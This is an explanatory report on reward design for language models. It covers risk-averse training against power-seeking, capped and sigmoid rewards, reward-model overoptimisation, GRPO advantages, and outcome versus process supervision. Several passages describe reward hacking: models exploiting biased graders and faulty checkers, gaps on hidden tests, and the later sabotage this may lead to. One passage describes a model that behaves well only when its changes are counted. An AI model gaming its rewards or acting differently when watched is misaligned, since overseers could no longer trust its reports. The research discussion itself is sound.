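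Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained or steered the model towards risk-averse choices at low stakes, then measured how often it chose a safe "Cooperate" option at astronomically high stakes.

| Method | Rate of choosing to cooperate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 2% |
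| Adding a risk-averse direction to the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |
| Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 52% |
| Training on examples of risk-averse answers | About 70% |

The effect carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But they conclude that the behaviour is not yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. If ten copies of a model each independently had a 70% chance of cooperating, all ten would cooperate less than 3% of the time. The fortunes in the test were also imaginary, so the results are weaker evidence of what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

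*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains models on a written description of the character they should have, without labelled examples of correct choices. This matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with. Descriptions of what the model is like worked better than instructions about how to proceed. The training also changed other behaviour relevant to safety. Thornley and MacAskill had suggested this could happen, because a model trained to avoid risk might take on the wider character of someone who avoids risk and become timid, unambitious or easily satisfied.

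## What does a cap on the reward change in training?

Developers usually have no formula for how helpful a language model's answers are, so they train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward in training. These scores have no upper limit, so a developer who only wants good answers ends up training for an open-ended quantity. Capping the scores, or making them level off, removes much of the pressure to keep raising them.

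### Why learned scores have no ceiling

A reward model typically learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. It gives each answer a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 88% if the first answer scores 2 points higher, 98% if it scores 4 points higher, and 99.8% if it scores 6 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices more probable. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between scores, so the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural top, because the probability approaches 1 without reaching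 it. The labels record only which answer was better, not whether either was good enough.

### Pushing the score too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training pushes such a score up. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then raised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

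They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model by the *KL divergence*, the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers *x*. Here Q(x) is the probability of an answer under the starting model and P(x) its probability afterwards. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

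The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about 6 answers gives a *d* of 1 and a gold score of 0.75. The gold score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, *d* is 3 and the gold score falls back to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

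Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built biases into its graders, such as favoring answers that praise themselves. The biased score kept rising while the unbiased one fell or levelled off.

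The safe amount of optimisation also depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, moving further from the starting model risks over-optimisation without offering more improvement. In their experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people, M ran from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Collecting more labels therefore raises the safe amount of optimisation only slowly.

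### Rewards that level off

Instead of choosing when to stop, developers can make further increases in the score worth less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward, compares the score *r* of a new answer with the score r_ref of an answer the starting model gives to the same prompt:

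reward = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the new answer. The table shows how much one more point adds to this reward and to one with a plain cap at 5.

| Points above the reference answer | Sigmoid reward | Gain from one more point | Gain under a cap at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 | 1 |
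| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0 |

The plain cap is satiable. The sigmoid is bounded but still open-ended, like n/(n + 1), although the remaining gains soon become tiny.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a *critic*, another model that predicts how much reward is still to come. After one pass through the data, a language model judge compared Gemma's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The win rates below adjust for answer length.

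| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid reward | 70.8% |

Training on the unshaped score badly damaged the model's output. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the model strung together technical and aerospace terms with almost no meaning. Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rose with the average score, so a higher score could always earn more reward later. When Fu and colleagues used fixed ceilings instead, lower ones reduced the reward hacking.

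They also found that the reward model's preferences stopped tracking the judge's once the predicted probability passed about 0.8, which an answer reaches when it scores 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that point, where the scores are least reliable, the sigmoid reward can still rise by a fifth of its range, so the sigmoid reduces the incentive to exploit errors without removing it.

The sigmoid did little to improve the best version of the model during training. Its main benefit was keeping the model good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. Another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse even with the unshaped reward.

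In the experiments in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a plain cap reduced hacking but treated excellent and acceptable answers alike, and sometimes gave worse results than no cap. A single cap also may not suit every prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that prompts differ in the highest reward a good answer can earn. If the cap is 10 and an honest answer to some prompt can reach only 7, training keeps pushing for the last 3 points, which the model may be able to get only through shortcuts. Measuring each score against a reference answer, as Fu and colleagues do, partly adjusts for these differences.

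*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests an upper limit on a bonus. Training a small model only to satisfy checkable instructions lowered the quality of its answers from 3.98 to 2.16. To correct this, the paper adds a bonus for answers to which a reference model assigns about the same likelihood as ordinary good ones. Quality was 4.01 when the likelihood that earned the bonus had both a lower and an upper limit, and 3.51 without the upper limit. When the bonus grew with likelihood, quality was 1.91 and answers were more than three times as long as the original model's. With both limits, however, the model satisfied only 29% of the instructions, compared with 41% without any bonus.

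### When a penalty for drifting fails

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward, hoping to keep the model's answers close to those that the reward model can judge accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

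The failure occurs when errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *t* falls more slowly than exponentially as *t* grows. Suppose a model answers as before almost every time, but with probability 10/*t* it gives an answer with a mistaken reward above *t*. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, whatever *t* is. The KL divergence depends on how likely the starting model was to give such answers. The table compares a heavy tail, where that probability is 1/*t*³, with a light one, where it is e^(−*t*).

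| t | Chance of such an answer after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the model behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so users see no improvement. With a heavy tail, the average reward still rises by at least 10, while the penalty is close to zero. With a light tail, the model cannot get this increase with such a small penalty.

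Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. These results don't rule out ordinary over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty works if errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, but they suspect that real errors are not independent. That would explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

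A cap on the reward for each answer prevents the catastrophic case. If no answer can earn more than 1, an answer that the model gives 0.001% of the time adds at most 0.00001 to the average. But the cap has to apply before averaging. If developers instead apply a sigmoid to the average reward, a few absurdly overrated answers can still bring it close to the highest possible value. Where the cap applied mattered in a similar way for the satisficer that was indifferent between nine certain paperclips and a hopeless gamble.

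A satiable reward misstates an open-ended objective, so a cap can be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues also give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason under a capped reward to distinguish large gains from enormous ones, or large losses from ruinous ones.

### Pass or fail, task by task

For many tasks, a program can check the result and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Since no attempt can earn more than 1, the reward is satiable task by task. Developers often use such rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an *advantage*:

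advantage = (reward − group mean)/population standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a coding assistant makes eight attempts and seven pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.875, and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.331. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.125/0.331, or about +0.38, and the failure gets −0.875/0.331, or about −2.65.

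| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | |

When all eight attempts at a task pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task's rewards no longer change the model. A small constant in the denominator avoids dividing zero by zero. If an attempt fails later, the rewards affect training again. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a pass as the square root of the ratio of failures to passes, so a lone lucky guess among seven failures gets seven times the weight of each pass when seven of the eight attempts succeed.

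Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation also sets the strength of the group's whole update. The update is strongest when the group is evenly split between passes and failures, and zero when the group is unanimous. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, all eight have the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when *p* is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. On a dataset of about 216,000 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Some of these groups would consist entirely of failures, so a zero update does not always mean that the model has succeeded.

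As a model improves, more of its groups become unanimous. In one training run described in *PAPO* (2026), the share of attempts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy levelled off. Researchers usually treat unanimous groups as wasted computation. DAPO, one of the methods that Bay and Yearick analyse, discards them and samples more. *AAPO* (2025) changes the advantage calculation so that they still update the model. That may make training more efficient, but it also removes the point at which a solved task stops changing the model.

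### What a small bonus does

Developers often want correct answers to be short or fast as well, so they add a bonus or a small penalty to the reward. Suppose all eight attempts pass, four in 200 words and four in 210, and each word reduces the reward by 0.0001. The rewards are then 0.98 and 0.979, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. The shorter attempts get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, the same as if the longer ones had failed.

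Making the penalty ten times smaller would not change these numbers, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. But if one of the eight attempts fails, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and a difference of ten words changes the advantage by only about 0.003. The penalty is therefore negligible while the model is still learning the task, but it determines the advantage once every attempt passes. The satiable reward then becomes open-ended, because a shorter answer earns more as long as the attempts differ in length.

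*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses the same effect in groups where every attempt fails. The weight on the bonus cancels out, so even a bonus that is a small part of the return can dominate the update. The division can also magnify noise in learned scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this in image generation, where similar pictures get nearly equal scores and training then exploits the meaningless differences between them.

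GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also weaken the effect of the sigmoid reward. If four answers score 6 points above the reference and four score 7, the sigmoid compresses their rewards to 0.9975 and 0.9991. GRPO then turns these into −1 and +1, as it would have with the original scores. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit under GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unshaped reward and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. They attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO having no critic for the sigmoid to stabilise, but the division is another possible reason.

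Developers can subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The word penalty would then produce advantages of only ±0.0005. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a learned reward model provided the scores. Alternatively, developers can make the bonus satiable too, for example by giving the full bonus to any correct answer under 300 words. Once all eight attempts were correct and under 300 words, every advantage would again be zero.

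### What a cap does not fix

A cap limits the size of a mistaken reward but does not correct the mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Over 20 rounds, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. If every attempt had a 99.4% chance of acceptance, all eight answers would be accepted in about 95% of groups of eight. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so the reward would then do little to change the model, even though nearly all its answers were wrong.

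Ordinary tests can leave a similar gap. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents earned nearly full marks on visible tests but did worse on hidden tests of the same specification. Stronger models had a smaller gap, but no model eliminated it.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models which learn to hack rewards in training may go on to more serious misbehaviour outside the task, such as sabotage. If a cap reduces the reward from hacking, it may also reduce this risk. But the experiments with capped rewards mostly measured answer quality, which does not show what objective a model has learned.

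Even with a perfect checker, a satiable reward does not determine which objective the model learns, just as the delivery robot's reward did not. Suppose the coding assistant passes all twelve tests in each of eight attempts, but in four of them also rewrites files that the user never mentioned. Every attempt gets the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero, so the update favours neither rewriting those files nor leaving them alone. Developers could penalise each change the assistant makes after the twelfth test passes, but it might learn to leave files alone only when its changes are being counted.

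## When can the result be judged, and when must the steps be?

Outcome supervision suits an attainable goal because the goal ends in a state that someone can check. A trainer who wants ten chairs, for example, can count them when the work is finished. An ongoing pursuit, such as keeping a room warm or a company healthy, has no final state to check, so the trainer has to judge the agent's conduct along the way or choose an interim measure, such as this quarter's profit. Many interim measures have no upper limit, so an agent trained on profit can learn to pursue ever more of it when the trainer wanted a healthy company.

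This argument is roughly right, but it treats two questions as one: whether a task ends, and whether the trainer can see how it went.

### A warm room and a thirty-year forecast

Keeping a room at 20 degrees is a task with no end, but a trainer can divide it into one-day episodes and count the minutes the room spends between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. This is outcome supervision, because the feedback comes only at midnight, when each episode ends. The score also has a maximum, because a day has only 1,440 minutes. So an ongoing task doesn't necessarily require the trainer to judge steps, and an interim measure can be satiable.

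Judging by results can discourage a useful action when most of its benefit comes after the episode ends. Suppose servicing the boiler puts the room out of range for 10 minutes but prevents a 10% chance of a day-long breakdown some time in the next two months. In a one-day episode, the service lowers the expected score because nearly all of its benefit comes later. In a two-month episode, it adds 10 minutes out of range but prevents 144 on average. The trainer can switch to two-month episodes, which yield only six results a year, or reward the service directly, which is process supervision.

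Judging by results is even harder when failures are rare. A plant operator who skips safety checks, and so runs a 1% risk of an accident each year, still has about a 90% chance of having no accidents in ten years. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an operator is careful, so inspectors look at whether the checks are being done.

A thirty-year forecast is the opposite case. The agent finishes as soon as it states a probability, and anyone can check the result in 2056, but no trainer can wait that long. Even then, one result would be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22, where lower is better. Single scores vary so much that it would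 take more than 300 independent forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence. The trainer therefore has to judge the reasoning behind the forecast, or train on questions that resolve within a month and hope the skill carries over.

The choice between judging the result and judging the steps therefore depends on whether the trainer can see a trustworthy result soon enough and often enough. With an attainable goal, the trainer usually can, which is why the original argument often works.

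### Ought's case for judging the work

In 2022, Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, argued that developers should supervise process wherever they can. It applied this idea to building systems as well as training them. Developers of an outcome-based system tune all its parts together to raise one overall score. A process-based system consists of parts whose roles a person can understand, and developers judge each part by how well it does its job.

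People already trust some work because they understand the steps behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules. Ought's example was a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system would clarify the question, list candidate papers, and ask whether each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial and had a low risk of bias. It would then summarise the papers that passed. A supervisor can check each of these answers without learning whether the iron helped.

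Ought gave two reasons for supervising the process rather than outcomes. First, outcome data is hard or impossible to collect for many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy and AI alignment research. It is much easier to collect for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations, so developers who can train only on outcomes will make AI better at predicting "30-minute consequences, not 30-year consequences". Second, a measure of success can't fully separate what is good from what seems good, so a capable enough system will raise its score by corrupting sensors or institutions if that is easier.

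The first reason holds only if someone can split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought called the fundamental problem to solve. Process supervision also relies on lessons from past outcomes more than the argument implies. People usually trust a way of working because they have seen how similar work turned out. Researchers, for example, prefer randomised trials to anecdotes partly because anecdotes have misled them. Process supervision is therefore less useful for a task unlike any that people have seen through to the end.

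Ought's main worry about its own proposal was competition from systems trained end to end. Developers can take a system made of meaningful parts and adjust every part to raise one overall measure. The system almost always improves by that measure, but the parts soon stop making sense on their own. For example, MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, contains a network that looks like a model of the game. The network was trained only to help predict good moves, so it need not represent anything a person would recognise. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already beaten more structured ones.

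Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system could resist this pull because one part would reject another's proposed change if it improved results but made the parts' roles less clear. But Ought conceded that this defence works only within a single system and needs a fairly sharp distinction between parts with clear roles and parts without them.

The pull toward end-to-end training is strongest when the measure is open-ended. If a hospital needs a tool that finds 95% of the relevant trials, and a process-based tool does that, end-to-end training adds nothing by the hospital's standard. It can still produce a tool that ranks higher by the share of trials found, and developers often compete on rankings.

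### Two experiments in mathematics

Mathematics was convenient for comparing the two kinds of supervision because people can check both the answer and the steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison in 2022, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. Outcome supervision led to about as many wrong final answers as process supervision and needed fewer labels. But getting the steps right required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them. The team's best results reduced wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

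Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions. They then compared it with an outcome reward model by having each pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. The process reward model picked a right answer for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the outcome reward model and 70% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which could explain part of the gap, but smaller experiments with matched data also favoured process supervision.

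The choice between outcome and process supervision depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs only the final answer can accept outcome supervision. Someone who needs a proof, or a legal opinion that will stand up in court, is asking for the reasoning itself, so an error in the steps makes the work defective.

### Where step labels come from now

Human step labels are accurate but expensive. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways to replace most of them. Some projects use formal proof software to find errors in steps. Others start with a small set of human examples and expand it automatically, or ask people only about steps where the automatic labels are uncertain. Newer process reward models often write a critique of a step before scoring it.

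A common automatic method scores a step by restarting the model from it several times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution takes 80. The score can still mislead. A faulty step may score high because the model corrects the mistake later, and a sound step in a very hard proof may score low because few continuations complete the proof.

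All of this assumes that someone or something can judge a step when it appears. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) explicitly assumes that a checker, given the problem and the earlier steps, can tell whether the next step is justified. This assumption suits algebra, but *The Critical Horizon* lists cases where it fails, such as a component that no one can test until it is assembled, or a customer whose reaction to one contact with a company depends on the next. In such cases, a trainer can judge only the whole.

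### Why totals can be enough

Step labels cost more than final verdicts, so it matters how much more a learner can gain from them. Jia and colleagues proved that this advantage is limited under certain conditions. To see why, suppose a workshop can cut wood with a saw or a laser and join it with glue or screws, and a customer scores only the finished chair.

| | Glue | Screws |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw** | 5 | 7 |
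| **Laser** | 6 | not tried |

If each choice contributes separately to the score, screws add 2 and the laser adds 1, so the untried combination should score 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. The learner can't tell how much of the 5 came from sawing, but no decision depends on that. With 20 steps and two options at each, there are more than a million combinations but only 20 differences to learn. If the scores had no noise, 21 well-chosen totals would be enough to find them.

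The method that Jia and colleagues analyse likewise finds step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then gives those rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm that expects feedback on every step. Overrating one step and underrating another can cancel out in the total, so the errors may go unnoticed. The proof shows that such errors do little harm when many recorded attempts pass through the same intermediate states. If attempts with different beginnings reach the same state, an error that varied with the beginning would show up in the totals.

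For tasks of *H* steps and *D* recorded attempts, the error in estimating how well a new policy would do is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(R/δ)/D),

where *R* is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage, meaning how well the recorded data represent the new policy. It is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any action in any state more common than it was in the data. Suppose the data came from tossing a coin at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the state records only which step the agent has reached, no action becomes more than twice as common, so *C* is 2. The complete sequence becomes 2²⁰ times as common, or about a million. Researchers had feared that learning from outcomes would depend on the million. Jia and colleagues showed that it depends on the 2.

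Outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision only "up to polynomial factors in horizon", and those factors can be large. In the formula, the number of attempts needed grows with H³, where H is the number of steps, and H³ is 8,000 for a 20-step task. The formula gives an upper limit, so the difference in practice may be smaller, but it could still be large.

Language models also fit the coverage condition badly. If the state is all the text written so far, two derivations never reach the same state again once they differ, and the 2 in the example becomes a million again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method that trains on preferences token by token. The comparison between outcome and process supervision still holds, because learning from step rewards depends on the same coverage figure in the worst case. But the guarantee may then require an impossible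 amount of data for both.

### Turning results into step scores

Jia and colleagues also ask which step scores a trainer can safely derive from results. A trainer can estimate a step's *Q-value* by restarting the model from that step. The Q-value is the expected final result if the model takes the step and then continues with its current behavior. A step's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the result expected before the model chose the step, so it measures how much the step improved the expected result.

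Suppose a coding assistant can patch a program or rewrite it. It currently patches, and the program passes 80% of the tests. If the assistant rewrote the program and then continued as it does now, the program would pass none, but it would pass them all if the assistant continued better.

| Plan | Final result | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, then continue as now | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
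| Rewrite, then continue well | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2 |

The rewrite gives a better result than the patch, but rewarding Q-values favours the patch, while rewarding advantages favours the rewrite. Jia and colleagues prove that, in general, the plan with the highest total advantage also has the best result, because the advantages of any policy add up to how far a plan improves on that policy. They also show that Q-values can lead to a policy that falls short by at least a third of the maximum return, and they criticise the use of Q-values as step rewards for language models.

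Advantages let a trainer give feedback on steps without anyone labeling them. But the trainer still needs to restart the task from the middle and check the results, so advantages don't help with a forecast for 2056, whose result can't be checked yet.

### When results are not enough

The theorem about totals covers learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. With outcome supervision, an agent that gathers its own data can do much worse. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient algorithm for learning from outcomes when a single distribution of data could cover everything the agent might do. They also construct a task where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with *d*, the number of features that determine the reward, under outcome supervision, but only with *d*² under step rewards. The task has only two steps, so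 its length doesn't explain the gap.

The two-stage method from the fixed-data case can also fail here. If the agent first fits step rewards to the totals and then uses those rewards to guide exploration, a wrong estimate may keep it from making the attempts that would correct the error. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating the rewards and the values of actions together.

*The Critical Horizon*, by Seyed Emadi, argues that long tasks have a further problem. Later steps blur the effects of earlier ones, so the final result carries less information about a step the further back it lies. In a simplified form, the number of steps over which a result is still informative is

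ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η),

where *n* is the number of results, Δ² is the strength of the original signal and η is the share of it that survives each step. Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a Δ² of 0.2. If 85% of the signal survives each stage, the final test is informative for about 47 stages, and the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. If 90% survives, the figure is 72 and the final test is enough. Extra data helps slowly. At 85%, ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages. Running several continuations from the same point also helps less than it seems to, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of continuations is worth at most 10 independent ones.

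Emadi notes that this does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because in his setting their measure of coverage grows exponentially with task length. How much the lost signal matters depends on the objective. If an early step barely affects the result, a trainer who cares only about the result loses little by misjudging that step, at least while the agent continues as it does now. The same mistake matters much more to a trainer who needs every step to be valid.

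### The claim of 6.7 times fewer examples

Guo (2026) claims in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, that process supervision needs fewer examples than outcome supervision by a factor of about n/ln n for chains of *n* steps. This factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

The comparison covers training a verifier, a model that decides whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. It does not cover training the model that does the reasoning, though Guo argues the factor carries over to reinforcement learning with a reward for each step. The comparison also assumes "chain non-redundancy", meaning that different models can give the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently. This assumption is plausible for language models, but where it fails, Guo finds no difference beyond a constant factor.

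The figure of 6.7 comes from the formula, although one passage of the thesis describes it as a measurement. The measured ratio was 4.8, on competition mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4 for that length, or 4.1 after adjusting for label errors. The measured ratio therefore fits reasonably well, but many other formulas would also fit a single measurement.

The theory behind it is weaker. Guo grants that the limits on the number of examples are too loose to be meaningful at practical sizes, and relies on the ratio between them. But the two printed error limits differ only by a factor of ln *T*/ln(*T*/*n*), where *T* is the number of examples and *n* is the number of steps. With a million examples and 20 steps, that factor is about 1.3, so the error limits alone don't establish a ratio of 6.7.

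As Guo says, the result is compatible with that of Jia and colleagues, since a factor of n/ln n is well within a polynomial factor. A developer paying for labels could accept both results, and would then want to know whether a step label costs less than about five times its share of the cost of a final verdict.

### Learning to judge steps from results alone

Training on results can also teach a model to work in steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a puzzle in which a model sees the links of two separate chains and must find the end of the chain that contains a given point. The reward depends only on the last thing the model writes. The model can't find the answer in a single step, but it can by following the links one at a time. The paper's full title adds the condition "only with the right data".

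*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the judge. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or not, and then predicts whether the solution is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, with no feedback on its step labels. But checking steps carefully makes the final prediction more reliable, so training improves both.

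The result was tested on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score balances accuracy on faulty and sound solutions.

| Judge | Labels used to train it as a judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels from Lightman and colleagues | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained as a judge | None | 60.3 |
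| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Automatic step labels and a stronger model's judgements | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained by Fan and colleagues | 3,200 labelled results | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, untrained as a judge | None | 87.9 |

The models differ in age and size, so the comparison with the human labels isn't a fair test of the labels. The gain from 60.3 to 85.2 is better evidence because both scores come from the same model. Training helped much less in a practical use of such judges, choosing among eight answers to a problem, where it raised the share of right choices only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

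Fan and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality about information, measured in bits. The information about the steps in the judge's written thoughts is at least

H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R).

The first term is how uncertain the result is before the judge starts thinking. The second is the uncertainty left by the judge's error rate. The third is how uncertain the result would remain even if the judge knew which steps were valid. Suppose half the solutions are correct, a first look reveals nothing, and the trained judge is wrong 5% of the time. The first two terms are then 1 and 0.29 bits. If valid steps guarantee a right result, the third is 0, and the thoughts must contain at least 0.71 bits about the steps. If knowing which steps are valid predicts the result only 80% of the time, the third term is 0.72 bits, and the thoughts are no longer guaranteed to contain any information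 about the steps.

The inequality suggests three ways the effect could fail. The judge may be able to guess the result from a shortcut, training may not make the judge's predictions accurate, or the steps may not determine the result. Fan and colleagues add that the original model may be too weak to reason faithfully in steps.

Fan and colleagues found signs of several of these. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct soon improved at predicting results, but its step judgements peaked early and then got worse, probably because it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the same model first trained on a stronger reasoning model's output did not have this problem. When they made a model give its labels without reasoning first, training raised its F1 by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first.

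The effect was also smaller for agents that use tools. Accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average for the three models tested, though one model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on one set of tasks. An agent often fails because it never looked something up or gave up too early, and then there may be no wrong step to find. Trainers most need a judge of steps on long, open tasks, where results also provide the least information about the steps.

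### What laboratories reward

Published accounts suggest that developers mostly reward results when a program can check them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as common in mathematics, coding, games and simulations. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were still largely trained to reason using reward models that judge only final answers. When no program can check an answer, people usually compare whole outputs. Chen and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of this.

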